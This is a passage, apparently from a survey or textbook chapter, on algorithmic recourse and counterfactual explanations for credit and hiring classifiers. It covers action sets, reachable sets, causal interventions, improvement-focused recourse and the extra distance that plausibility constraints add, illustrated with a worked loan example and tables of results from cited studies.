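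This cost is useful for an audit, since it shows that she cannot succeed without moving some feature by at least 16.5 percentiles. For advice, Ustun and colleagues prefer a cost that adds up the effort over all features and treats progress as harder near the top. For a feature that has to rise, it can be written as

log[(1 − Q(x)) / (1 − Q(x + a))]

The measured effort is 0.11 for moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile and 0.69 for moving from the 90th to the 95th. If the applicant starts at the 40th percentile for income and the 50th for savings, the action that takes the least effort is now to raise income by £8,500 and savings by only £500. The advice therefore depends on how the bank measures effort, even when the action set is the same.

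To give people a choice of changes, the method solves the programme again after excluding the combination of features it has just used. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a flipset.

### How a model's design affects recourse

Ustun and colleagues used their method to study how ordinary decisions in building a model affect the people it refuses. In one experiment, they trained logistic regression models on the records of 30,000 credit-card holders, using increasingly strong penalties to make the models use fewer features. They assumed that people could change only their education and their spending and payment patterns. The error rate barely changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people were left with no recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording only recent defaults instead,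 so that an old default eventually stops affecting the decision.

Another experiment compared a model trained on everyone in the Give Me Some Credit data with one trained without the people under 35. Each model was set to approve 10% of applicants. The median young adult had to move some feature by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. The difference was smaller for other age groups. Young people could make the same changes in both cases, so they needed a larger change under the second model because its training data left them out.

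Some flipsets in the paper obey the action set but are still poor recommendations. One, for a 28-year-old, includes making one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, which is bad advice. In another, an applicant who wanted to borrow $7,432 over three years would instead borrow $912 over seven months and get a telephone, which would not provide the money they needed.

### People with no recourse

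For a linear classifier that approves some profiles and refuses others, Ustun and colleagues show how recourse depends on the features:

- If people can change every feature freely, everyone has recourse.
- If the features have no upper or lower limits, one changeable feature that affects the score is enough.
- If the features have limits and at least one is immutable, some people may have no recourse.

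In the loan example, an income of 39.5 would be enough for the applicant at her present age and savings. But if her income can rise by at most £5,000 and her savings by at most £2,000, she can gain only 9 of the 9.5 points she needs, so she has no recourse. If the limit on savings were £2,250, she could gain all 9.5. Whether she has recourse therefore depends on a £250 difference in the estimate of how much she can save.

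Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, prove similar results for in-context predictors. A bank using such a predictor gives a ready-made model some past cases with their outcomes, followed by the new case, instead of training a model on its records. Dong and colleagues show that one actionable feature is enough to give everyone recourse if all features are unbounded, but that some people may have no recourse if features are bounded and at least one is immutable.

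They analyse a simplified model with a single layer of linear attention, which gives the score

f(x) = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ S w

Here w contains the true weights for the task, S summarises how the features vary in the example cases, and Γ reflects how they varied in the model's original training. For a fixed set of examples, the score is linear in x, so the results resemble those of Ustun and colleagues. A different set of examples changes S and therefore the score's weights. When features have limits, an applicant could have recourse with one selection of past cases and none with another, even though neither she nor the model has changed.

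Dong and colleagues warn that loose bounds permit unrealistic changes, while tight ones can make recourse seem impossible when it isn't. Ustun and colleagues recommend erring on the loose side, because any drastic changes required will appear as high costs in an audit.

### Reachable sets

Kothari and colleagues avoid most disputes over bounds by using only rules that apply to everyone, such as physical limits and the way the data encode categories. From these rules they construct a reachable set, which contains every profile a person could attain:

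R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

If the classifier rejects every profile in this set, the person has no recourse. The test uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works for any kind of model, and an auditor can use the same sets to test several models.

Their introductory example has two features: whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but not back. In the data, 27 of the 42 older reapplicants defaulted and 15 repaid, while most people in every other group repaid. The most accurate classifier therefore refuses the older reapplicants and approves everyone else. None of the 42 can become younger or undo their earlier application, so each one's reachable set contains only their present profile, and none of them has recourse, including the 15 who repaid.

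To build a reachable set, the method finds the smallest permitted action, adds the resulting profile to the set, excludes that action and repeats until no actions remain. The number of profiles can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the method splits the features into groups that no rule links to one another, lists the options within each group and combines them. If it has to stop early, any approved profile it has found still proves that recourse exists, but recourse may exist even if it has found none.

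A low error rate can be enough to guarantee that an applicant has recourse. Suppose 8% of the good borrowers in a dataset have profiles that the applicant could reach, and the classifier wrongly refuses 5% of the good borrowers. Even if all its mistakes were among the profiles she could reach, it would still approve some of those profiles.

The table shows the share of refused people without recourse in Kothari and colleagues' experiments. HELOC contains applications for credit secured on a home.

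| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The random forest did worst on two datasets and best on the third, so a lender cannot rely on any one type of model to provide recourse. On HELOC, the random forest and the boosted trees were about equally accurate, so a lender could leave fewer people without recourse by choosing the boosted trees.

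For these models and features, the percentages are minimums, because personal circumstances can only reduce a person's options further. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to find harmful models, not to declare models safe. The test requires features with discrete values, so they divided continuous features such as income into bands. A test on continuous features would have to sample profiles and could give only a probable answer.

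Simpler methods can make recourse appear far more common than it is. Kothari and colleagues applied Ustun and colleagues' method to HELOC, enforcing only the rules on direction of change and whole-number values. About 99% of the people refused by logistic regression seemed to have recourse, but under the full rules 22.2% had none. DiCE, a widely used method that generates several different counterfactuals, suggested changes that broke the rules for 42.1% of the people refused by the boosted trees. It found nothing for another 42.7%, about half of whom did have recourse.

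A decision that a person cannot change is not always a flaw in the classifier. Kothari and colleagues point out that a content-moderation system should not let people evade detection by altering a few features. The case for recourse is strongest where people have a claim to influence the decision, as in lending and hiring.

### Who decides what a person can change

An action set contains changes to features, but people do not act on features directly. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a loan applicant who is advised to increase his income. He could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. If the lender also considers how long he has been with his current employer, a new job could raise his income and still leave him without the loan. Barocas and colleagues, and later Verma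 and colleagues, conclude that an explanation should also tell people what must not change.

The time an action takes matters too. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait. If he needs the loan now and has a better-paid job available, income is the more useful feature to mention. The lender's data don't show which of these situations he is in.

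A bank may leave a change out of the action set because it is impossible, because it is difficult or because asking for it would be improper, and these reasons should be handled differently. Becoming younger is impossible for everyone, so a fixed rule should exclude it. Taking a better-paid job may be very difficult for someone caring for a parent, but she may still be willing to do it. The cost function should account for that difficulty, because a rule excluding the change could lead the bank to tell her, wrongly, that she has no recourse.

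Divorce is possible, and may even be easy for some people, but a bank should not ask for it. Ustun and colleagues list marital status as a feature that should not count as actionable. If divorce is the only way an applicant could get the loan, an audit should record that she has no recourse. The fault is then in the model, which gives marital status so much weight.

Other judgements are less obvious. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that advice to cut non-essential spending depends on a view of what is essential. A bank might count church donations or family gatherings as non-essential, though the applicant may value them more than the loan.

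One response is to let applicants set the rules. *RealAC* (Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) allows users to freeze any feature they cannot or do not want to change, and copies its original value into the counterfactual. The experiments used randomly generated preferences, so they do not show whether applicants could describe their own limits accurately. For cases where people disagree about the rules, Kothari and colleagues suggest testing for recourse with only the rules that everyone accepts. If a person has no recourse under those rules, adding the disputed ones cannot change that result.

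Letting the lender choose which changes to suggest gives it considerable power. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could direct applicants towards the interest rate that earns the lender the most. To give advice that suits an applicant's life, the lender would have to know about her health, family and plans, so an attempt to respect her autonomy would intrude on her privacy. They propose that lenders disclose how they generate explanations, and that lawmakers consider requiring lenders to act in the applicant's interest, as lawyers must for their clients.

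Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a related danger they call explanation hacking. A single decision may have thousands of counterfactuals, and a company can search through them for one that makes its model look fair. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until it gives a significant result. A bank that had to publish its action set and cost measure before searching would have less freedom to do this, though it could still choose rules that favour it.

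### Immutable attributes as evidence of discrimination

Verma and colleagues state that a counterfactual should never change an immutable feature, but they also say that a model is biased if changing a legally sensitive feature changes its prediction. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations limited to what is easy to change could hide such bias and lead people to believe they controlled an outcome that depended largely on their race.

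American credit law, by contrast, requires lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Barocas and colleagues quote the rule that a lender may not leave any of them out. Official guidance suggests comparing an applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off.

Suppose those people have an average income of 32, average savings of 5 and an average age of 40. The loan applicant is 2 points behind them on income, 2 on savings and 7.5 on age. Age is the main reason for her low score, yet an actionable counterfactual would mention only income and savings. She would get sound advice but would not learn how much her age had lowered her score.

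Sullivan and Kasirzadeh base their argument on an example in which a bank refuses a 65-year-old man a loan, mainly because of his age. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more. The explanation about debt and income implies that he should improve his finances, while the one about age reveals a policy that the bank may have to defend.

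They compare the first explanation to a landlord's excuse after a fire. The fire spread because the building's materials broke safety regulations, but the landlord tells the tenants that they could have stopped it by lining the walls with fountains instead of furniture and books. This may be true, and the tenants could act on it in their next flat, but it shifts the blame to them.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding. If a model's training allowed for the possibility of a fall in age, they see nothing wrong with a counterfactual that makes someone younger. Such an explanation can also help people plan by showing which options are unavailable to them.

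The comparison with the fire works because the landlord broke the law. A bank that refuses a loan to someone who could not afford the repayments may have done nothing wrong, and advice on how to qualify is then appropriate. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the applicant is sometimes responsible, but argue that well-documented bias in AI systems makes it unsafe to assume this. They do not offer a method for finding a decision's main reasons, and one of their suggestions, closeness to the decision boundary, depends on a disputed choice of distance, as they acknowledge. They argue persuasively against giving only actionable explanations, but much less persuasively against giving any.

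### Separate explanations for advice and for challenge

The bank could provide one explanation for contesting the decision and another for advising the applicant. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) argues that an explanation meant for contesting a decision must reflect the model's reasons, while advice can be more selective and should reflect how things work in the real world, though it does not claim that the two always differ. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise argues that neither can replace the other. It observes that the features that might make a decision unlawful or unfair tend not to be the ones an applicant can change.

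In the loan example, the bank would advise the applicant on her income and savings and also tell her that she would have got the loan at age 44. It would produce the second statement by lifting the rule that fixes age and holding everything else constant.

The bank might reply that her income also caused the refusal, since a higher income would have changed the decision too. Both statements are true. *Scope of Contestability* argues that a person should be able to demand that the decision be revoked on the basis of a counterfactual even when another one requires a smaller change.

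A more practical difficulty is the number of tests. Ruling out discrimination means checking every feature the bank should not use, and *Scope of Contestability* warns that the work increases sharply with the number of such features. Five yes-or-no features, for example, can change in 31 different combinations.

Even a complete set of tests can miss discrimination that makes approval harder without changing the decision. Suppose a bank deducts 5 points from members of one group, and a member of that group is 9.5 points short of approval. Changing her group leaves her 4.5 points short, so she is still refused and the test misses the deduction. The advice would reveal it, because she needs to earn £9,500 more, while an otherwise identical person outside the group needs only £4,500 more. Comparing the two amounts can therefore provide evidence for a challenge.

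Evidence of discrimination can also build up over many decisions. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) suggests that counterfactuals could expose it if they frequently included gender or keywords associated with women.

### When other features act as proxies

All these tests assume that the sensitive attribute is one of the classifier's features. Suppose the bank removes age and uses the number of years since an applicant opened her account:

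income + 2 × savings + 0.5 × account years ≥ 51

If everyone opened an account at 18, this rule makes the same decisions as the original one. Changing the applicant's recorded age has no effect, so testing for age discrimination this way finds none. The length of her account history also looks like an ordinary feature that can only increase, so a method might generate advice to wait until she has 26 years of it instead of 7. If postcode was a proxy for race, the output could even include moving house as useful advice.

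Testing for the proxy would mean changing account history along with age, which requires knowing how one affects the other. Race and gender raise a further problem. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh note that judging a counterfactual about someone's gender depends on a theory of what gender is. Without one, it is unclear which other facts about the person should change.

Comparing groups can reveal the effects of proxies without identifying the proxies. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on German Credit without gender, and found that the difficulty of recourse could still differ between men and women with the same actual outcome and similar predicted risks. A bank or regulator with records of gender could make this comparison, but a single applicant could not.

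A difference between groups in how much applicants must change to be approved does not by itself prove discrimination, because the groups may also differ in what they apply for. In the pair of similar applicants that Ustun and colleagues present, the man wanted to borrow $15,857 and the woman $7,432.

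## The view that achievable changes must follow cause and effect

An action set specifies which features a loan applicant can change, but not what else will change when she does. If she takes a better-paid job, her savings will probably grow too. If the bank's advice ignores such effects, she may make more effort than she needs to, or be refused even after she follows it fully.

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) look for the least demanding action that leads to approval once all its effects have occurred, rather than the closest approved profile.

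### From profiles to interventions

Their method needs a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each feature arises from its causes. Each equation includes a background term for influences that the features leave out, such as how thrifty a person is. Suppose that in the loan example

savings = 0.25 × income + u

where u is the background term, so each extra £1,000 of income adds £250 to savings. An intervention is an action that sets a feature to a new value. The method works out its effects in three steps:

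1. Infer the person's background terms from her present features. The applicant has savings of 4 on an income of 30, so u = 4 − 7.5 = −3.5.
2. Apply the action by replacing the equation for the feature she acts on. Her income becomes 30 + δ.
3. Recompute the other features with the same background terms. Her savings become 0.25 × (30 + δ) − 3.5, or 4 + 0.25δ.

Raising her income by δ adds δ to her score directly and 0.5δ through her savings. She is 9.5 points short, so she needs 1.5δ ≥ 9.5, and raising her income by 6.33 is enough. This brings her income to 36.33 and her savings to 5.58. If a method keeps savings at 4, the income rise it recommends is 9.5, which is 50% more. To match the recommended profile, she would also have to spend the £2,375 that her higher income added to her savings.

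Side effects can also work against her. Suppose the better-paid jobs are in a city with high rents, so each extra £1,000 of income reduces her savings by £300. Raising her income by 9.5 then gains 9.5 points but loses 5.7 from the lower savings, and the bank refuses her again. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a team moves a rice paddy uphill to increase its yield, but the air is colder there, so the move may not bring the predicted improvement.

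They prove that making the changes shown in a counterfactual will generally produce that counterfactual only if the changed features don't affect any others. They also prove that, if the causal model is correct, the lowest-cost intervention never costs more than a permitted action copied from a counterfactual.

In their loan example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and people save 30% of their salary. The closest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance. The smallest intervention raises the salary by $10,000, which also adds $3,000 to the balance. Measured against each feature's range in the data, the raise is about half as large a change as the $5,000 increase in the balance.

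The causal method was also tested on German Credit, with a model in which age and gender affect the size of the loan, and the size of the loan affects how long repayment takes. One 32-year-old man wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. Under the usual approach, he would have to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would have to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. These changes would take 42% less effort. Across 50 people who were refused, the usual approach required more effort than the causal method, on average 39% more with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree.

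These figures measure the size of the saving if the causal model is right, but they do not test the model. Karimi and colleagues chose which features affect which, then fitted the equations to the data by linear regression. The advice is also no use to the man if he needs the full $1,938.

### What an action changes

A causal model can also handle features such as a credit score, which change only as a result of other actions. Karimi and colleagues let the model compute such changes but forbid direct action on the feature. For an immutable attribute, they also forbid action on its causes.

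The causal model does not determine how an action combines with existing causes. Suppose the applicant's family gives her £2,000 and she goes on saving a quarter of any extra income. She then needs to earn only £3,670 more. If the bank instead models the gift as fixing her savings at £6,000, it will tell her to earn £5,500 more. Karimi and colleagues accept both kinds of intervention, but someone has to decide before the search begins which kind fits the feature.

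### Causal constraints without a full model

Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, want counterfactuals to respect cause and effect even when only some of the equations are known. They change the distance measure to

Σᵤ d(x′ᵤ, xᵤ) + Σᵥ d(x′ᵥ, fᵥ(causes of v in x′))

The first sum compares each feature whose causes are unknown with its original value. The second compares each feature whose causes are known with the value predicted from those causes in the counterfactual. If income rises, the rise in savings it causes no longer counts as an extra change.

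The expected value averages over people, so it can mislead an individual. Suppose the average background term for savings is −3, but the applicant's is −3.5. A counterfactual that fits the average relation has an income of 35.67 and savings of 5.92, and scores 60. If the applicant raises her income to 35.67, her savings reach only 5.42 and her score only 59. Karimi and colleagues criticise the method for lacking a clear step for inferring the individual's own background terms.

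Often no equation is known, so Mahajan and colleagues also use simpler rules. For a feature that can only rise, such as age, they add a penalty equal to the size of any fall. For a pair such as education and age, they fit a line so that one rises with the other. In a third version, people label sample counterfactuals as feasible or infeasible, and a VAE learns to produce more of the feasible kind.

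They tested these versions on Adult, the census income data, after selecting people so that high earners tended to be younger. They compared the versions with CEM, which uses an autoencoder to keep counterfactuals close to the data. Only about 40% of CEM's counterfactuals met the constraints on age and education. The version with explicit rules did best, as expected, since the same rules defined success. The version that learned from labels reached nearly 80% on the age rule with 100 labelled examples. The rule itself defined feasibility in this test, so the result does not show how well the method would work with labels from people, who may disagree or make mistakes.

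CEM's result is more informative, because CEM follows the data and still often recommended a lower age. The experiment confirms that closeness to the data does not prevent this failure. It does not show how common the failure is in ordinary data, because Mahajan and colleagues built their data to make a lower age look attractive.

### Whether closeness to the data implies feasibility

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Manifolds Entailed by Structural Causal Models*, derive two kinds of manifold from a causal model. One contains every profile that the equations can produce from some set of background terms. It corresponds to the usual data manifold and covers everybody who could appear in the data. The other contains only the profiles that one person can reach through a given set of actions. If the loan applicant can act only on her income, this second manifold is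 the line

savings = 0.25 × income − 3.5, with age fixed at 25

The 44-year-old with her income and savings lies on the manifold for the whole population but not on this line. Closeness to the data concerns the population manifold, while feasibility concerns the line, and neither has to contain the other.

A counterfactual can be close to the data but still infeasible. Mahajan and colleagues give the example of telling someone to get a master's degree without getting any older. The data may contain many 25-year-olds with a master's degree, but a 25-year-old without one will be older by the time she finishes. They make the same point about advice to become three years younger, which is infeasible even when a path through dense data leads there.

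The opposite failure occurs when an action overrides the process that produced the data. Karimi and colleagues suggest that the rice growers could build a heated greenhouse, which would cancel the effect of altitude on temperature. If every record comes from an open field, the data contain no warm paddies at high altitude, yet the growers can create one. Likewise, a gift could raise the loan applicant's savings to 8.75. Under the savings equation, that would need a background term of 1.25, but nobody in the data with her income has one above −1.5.

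Closeness to the data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for feasibility, though it can be evidence of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that when the data are a snapshot of people who regularly make the kind of change an action involves, such as changing jobs, a very low density may mean the action is unrealistic. The inference is weaker for a new grant or training scheme, because no one in the data has had the chance to use it.

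They look for actions that satisfy both criteria by measuring distance along the second manifold and making sparse regions count as longer. A short stretch of the path has its length multiplied by

(α·p(x) + β)^(−1/d)

where p is the density of the data, d is the number of features, and α and β set how strongly density matters. With three features, a stretch counts for half as much where the expression in brackets is eight times as large.

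The table compares this method with ordinary causal recourse, which minimises only the size of the action. COMPAS contains records used to predict reoffending.

| Data and classifier | Size of action: ordinary | Size of action: density-weighted | Path length: ordinary | Path length: density-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 1.49 | 1.58 | 4.05 | 1.32 |
| Adult, neural network | 1.84 | 1.91 | 5.66 | 1.52 |
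| COMPAS, linear | 0.75 | 0.79 | 2.63 | 2.27 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.79 | 0.85 | 2.69 | 2.19 |

The density-weighted method minimises path length, so it was bound to do well on that measure. The size of the gap on Adult is more informative. The method's actions were slightly larger than those of ordinary causal recourse, but its paths were about a third as long or less. The gap was similar when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the density without the causal model. Following cause and effect does not by itself keep a person near other real cases, so a causal method has to require that closeness separately. Sabu and colleagues accordingly define feasibility by actionability and causal constraints, without including plausibility.

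### Changing the decision or changing the outcome

Karimi and colleagues trace the effects of an action as far as the classifier's decision, but do not ask whether the action makes the applicant more likely to repay. For example, she could borrow £4,750 from a friend the week before applying, and the bank would approve her even though she was no better able to afford the loan.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* distinguishes acceptance, a change in the classifier's decision, from improvement, a change in the real outcome. In one example, a hospital uses a classifier to screen visitors for Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops and pass the screening, but would be just as likely to be infected. Vaccination would reduce the risk of infection. Symptoms help to predict infection because infection causes them, so changing the symptoms does not change the infection.

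ICR therefore searches for the action that solves

minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(Y = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 is the good outcome (such as repaying the loan), do(a) means that the person carries out action a, and γ is the required probability of success. Only actions on causes of Y can raise the probability that Y = 1, so the method excludes all other actions.

Nothing in the formula mentions the classifier, but an accurate classifier should recognise the improvement. Suppose its average score for people who take the action equals their probability of a good outcome, γ. Let η be the share of them it approves and t its cut-off. Approved people score at most 1 and refused people at most t, so

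γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which gives η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier approves at least 90% of them.

In a simulated hiring problem, the classifier predicted programming skill from causes such as a degree and from signs such as activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (recorded changes to code). Almost nobody who followed this advice became qualified. ICR recommended a degree or more experience, which took more effort but did make people qualified. All the experiments gave the methods a correct causal model, so they do not show how well ICR works with a mistaken one.

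A lender has an obvious reason to prefer improvement. *ICR* argues that if a lender guarantees approval for actions that improve nothing, it commits itself to wrong decisions, and if it gives no guarantee, its advice is less useful. The applicant's reason to prefer improvement is less clear, since an easier action may be all she needs to get the loan, provided she can repay it. *ICR* also accepts that people may be justified in gaming a classifier whose task is morally questionable. In hiring, even what counts as improvement may be unclear, because employers disagree about who is qualified.

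### When many people follow the same advice

Advice that changes only the signs of a good outcome can also stop working once many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) considers an employer that tells rejected programmers to be more active on GitHub. Software can generate commits automatically, so many applicants can follow the advice without learning anything. When the employer retrains its model on their records, GitHub activity is no longer a good sign of skill.

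Suppose a model relies on this sign alone and approves a group if at least half its members are qualified. At first there are 100 very active applicants, 80 of them qualified. Another 100 applicants, of whom 10 are qualified, then use software to look equally active. Now only 90 of the 200 are qualified, or 45%, so the retrained model rejects all 200. Following the advice didn't help the applicants who took it, and it harmed the 80 qualified applicants who never needed it.

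A master's degree in software engineering is different, because earning one teaches people to program. The degree is likely to keep leading to a higher score in future models, no matter how many applicants take the advice.

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the best possible retrained model still approves everyone who gained approval under the old one, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They prove that advice is valid in this sense if, among applicants with the same new features, knowing who acted on it gives no further information about who is qualified. Advice to inflate GitHub activity fails this condition, because applicants who inflated it are less likely to be qualified than others with the same features. Even advice to act on a cause of qualification can fail if its content depended on a sign of qualification, such as earlier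 GitHub activity.

In their experiments, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse often became invalid in this way, while ICR stayed valid across a wide range of simulated settings. They therefore advise recommending only actions that change causes of the outcome. The analysis assumes the decision-maker keeps the same cut-off. A lender with a fixed number of loans might raise it as more people qualified, and could then refuse some people even if the advice had improved everyone.

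### When an action takes time

Recourse can fail even if the classifier stays the same and nobody else acts. Suppose the loan applicant needs two years to raise her income by 6.33, and meanwhile rising prices reduce her savings by £500 a year. She gains one point for being two years older but loses two because her savings are £1,000 lower than expected. She therefore scores 59, and would have needed to raise her income by 7.

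De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study this problem with causal models in which features depend on earlier values and follow trends. They simulated ordinary counterfactual methods and two kinds of causal recourse, all in versions designed to tolerate some uncertainty about the person's features. By the fiftieth time step, the recommended actions succeeded less often when the trend was stronger, on both artificial and more realistic data, because a margin for error around the current features does not help enough if those features keep drifting.

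Their remedy is to choose an action that should work when the person completes it, which requires forecasting how the features will change. They find that the forecast can support advice based on the average for a group of similar people, but cannot identify the best action for one individual unless the future is fully determined. In their model, new background terms arise at every step, so knowing the applicant's present terms is not enough to predict random changes in her savings next year.

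### When nobody knows the causal model

The main objection to all these methods is that the causal model is rarely known. Wachter and colleagues avoided causal models partly for this reason, and Karimi and colleagues accept that this is their method's main limitation. The table shows what happens if the applicant raises her income by 6.33 and the savings equation is wrong.

| Effect of an extra £1,000 of income on savings | Savings afterwards | Score |
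|---|---|---|
| + £250, as the model assumes | 5.58 | 60.0 |
| + £150 | 4.95 | 58.7 |
| None | 4.00 | 56.8 |
| − £300 | 2.10 | 53.0 |

The bank's records may not show which row is right. Applicants with higher incomes would tend to have more savings if income increased savings, but also if a good education increased both. In the second case, a pay rise alone might leave savings unchanged.

Karimi and colleagues reply that methods without a causal model also make a causal assumption, that features do not affect one another or that people can keep them fixed without effort. They are right, but this assumption is sometimes the safer one. If the bank tells the applicant to raise her income by 9.5, she will succeed in each of the first three rows of the table, though with unnecessary effort in two of them. She fails only if a higher income reduces her savings. A bank that is sure of the direction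 of an effect but not its size can therefore give cautious advice without a full model.

Another reply is to include the uncertainty in the search. Suppose the bank thinks that the extra savings per £1,000 are equally likely to be anywhere from £150 to £350. Raising income by 7.09 is then enough with 90% probability. This is slightly more than the 6.33 that the middle estimate requires, but the applicant is much less likely to fall short. The calculation still assumes that the true effect lies in that range, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the effect is zero.

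A method can also use a causal graph, which shows which features affect which others but not by how much. *ICR* includes a version that does this, building on *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020). It estimates the average effect of an action among people who share the features that the action leaves unchanged. For the loan applicant, these might be other 25-year-olds. The method cannot use her present savings to narrow the group, because her savings will change when she acts, so it ignores the fact that she saves less than most people on her income. The graph also has to be correct, and no unrecorded factor may influence more than one of the variables. *ICR* describes this second assumption as difficult to test. Education, for example, would violate it if the bank did not record applicants' education.

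Rules such as those of Mahajan and colleagues require less causal knowledge than a full causal model, since most people can agree that age never falls and that a degree takes time. The rules exclude impossible combinations but do not specify how much a pay rise will add to savings. Mahajan and colleagues also use labelled examples, which only works if people can recognise a feasible change. That is easier for a degree than for a credit score.

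Arefeen and colleagues try to do without causal knowledge. Their method, RealAC, measures how strongly each pair of features depends on each other in the original cases, and penalises a set of counterfactuals in which the dependence is stronger or weaker. The measure, called mutual information, can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. But it is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish income that increases savings from savings that increase income. It would also stay the same if higher incomes went with lower savings instead of higher savings, although other parts of the method may discourage that. RealAC can keep counterfactuals statistically similar to the original data, but this similarity does not show whether an applicant's savings will grow when she gets a pay rise.

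## How much further realistic and achievable counterfactuals lie

A density threshold, an action set and a causal constraint all exclude counterfactuals, so the closest one that remains can be farther away. In the loan example, the closest counterfactual raises savings by 4.75. The one near the data, with an income of 35 and savings of 6.25, requires a total change of 7.25, which is 53% more. Whether such an increase is worthwhile depends on how large it usually is and what the applicant gains from it.

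### Why the smallest distance can only grow

A search for the closest counterfactual takes the smallest distance in a set of candidates. A new requirement removes candidates and adds none, so the smallest remaining distance cannot be lower than before. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, a study of insurance pricing, prove a version of this for a requirement that limits the model's uncertainty. If v is the lowest achievable value of the search objective and α is the error rate that the requirement tolerates, then

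v(no requirement) ≤ v(α) ≤ v(α′) whenever α′ ≤ α

A stricter requirement adds at least as much distance as a looser one, and the added distance is infinite if no candidate meets the requirement. A requirement adds no distance if one of the closest counterfactuals found without it already meets it.

Suppose another refused applicant is 36, with an income of 30 and savings of 5.5. She scores 59, and her closest counterfactual has savings of 6. The bank has seen savings of 6 at that income, so staying near the data adds no distance. The 25-year-old has to go further because her closest counterfactual lies outside the data. With the density threshold that Artelt and Hammer use, her smallest total change was 6.8. If the bank accepted only the profile at the centre of its cloud of good borrowers, with an income of 38 and savings of 6, the change would be 10.

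Real cases set an upper limit on the distance to the nearest realistic counterfactual. The past applicant aged 29, with an income of 36 and savings of 6, is at a distance of 12. If the only requirement is to resemble a real case, her profile is a candidate, so the smallest distance is between 4.75 and 12. This range is wider for people who are less similar to any past successful applicant.

The argument compares the closest possible counterfactuals under a single distance measure. Many methods search by trial and error and miss the closest counterfactual, so an added requirement can happen to lead them to a closer one. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), cites evidence that several methods designed to withstand changes in the model often find closer counterfactuals than methods without that aim.

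Extra distance also doesn't always require extra effort. Under the savings equation used earlier, an applicant who raises her income by 6.33 ends up 7.91 from her original profile. The other 1.58 is money she saves because she earns more.

### Measurements of the extra distance

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compared methods that look for the smallest change with methods that keep the counterfactual in regions supported by the data. They prove that data-supported counterfactuals require larger changes under one fixed model. They also derive a general upper bound on the size of the change required when several models fit the data almost equally well, and they reject the common view that recommendations should generally be sparse.

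The NICE algorithm shows how the trade-off arises within a single search. It works as follows:

1. Find the nearest training case that belongs to the other class and that the classifier puts in that class.
2. List the features on which this real case differs from the case to be explained.
3. Try copying each of these features in turn, and calculate a reward for each result.
4. Keep the copy with the highest reward, and repeat with the remaining features until the class changes.

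The search always succeeds, because at worst it copies every value from the real case and so returns that case. The reward depends on whether the user wants sparsity, proximity or plausibility. The sparsity variant uses the gain in the classifier's score, the proximity variant uses the gain per unit of distance, and the plausibility variant multiplies the gain by the fall in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A fourth variant skips the copying and returns the real case.

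For the loan applicant, the search starts from the 29-year-old. The sparsity variant copies her income, which adds 6 points, and then her savings, which adds 4, and stops at a score of 60.5. The proximity variant copies savings first, because each unit of savings adds more points, and then income. Both end with an income of 36, savings of 6 and the same age, for a total change of 8. This is less than the 12 needed to match the real case but more than the minimum of 4.75. An income of 35.5 would have been enough, but NICE copies values only in full.

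Brughmans and colleagues compared these variants and six other algorithms on 200 cases from each of 40 datasets, with two classifiers. They ranked the ten algorithms on each case, with 1 as the best. The table gives average ranks for counterfactuals of a neural network. The last column shows how many of those counterfactuals were also valid for a random forest trained on the same data.

| Variant of NICE | Sparsity | Proximity | Plausibility (reconstruction error) | Plausibility (distance to five nearest real cases) | Valid for the forest |
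|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real case | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 1.92 | 94.3% |
| Plausibility | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 2.76 | 81.3% |
| Proximity | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 3.92 | 68.7% |
| Sparsity | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 68.3% |

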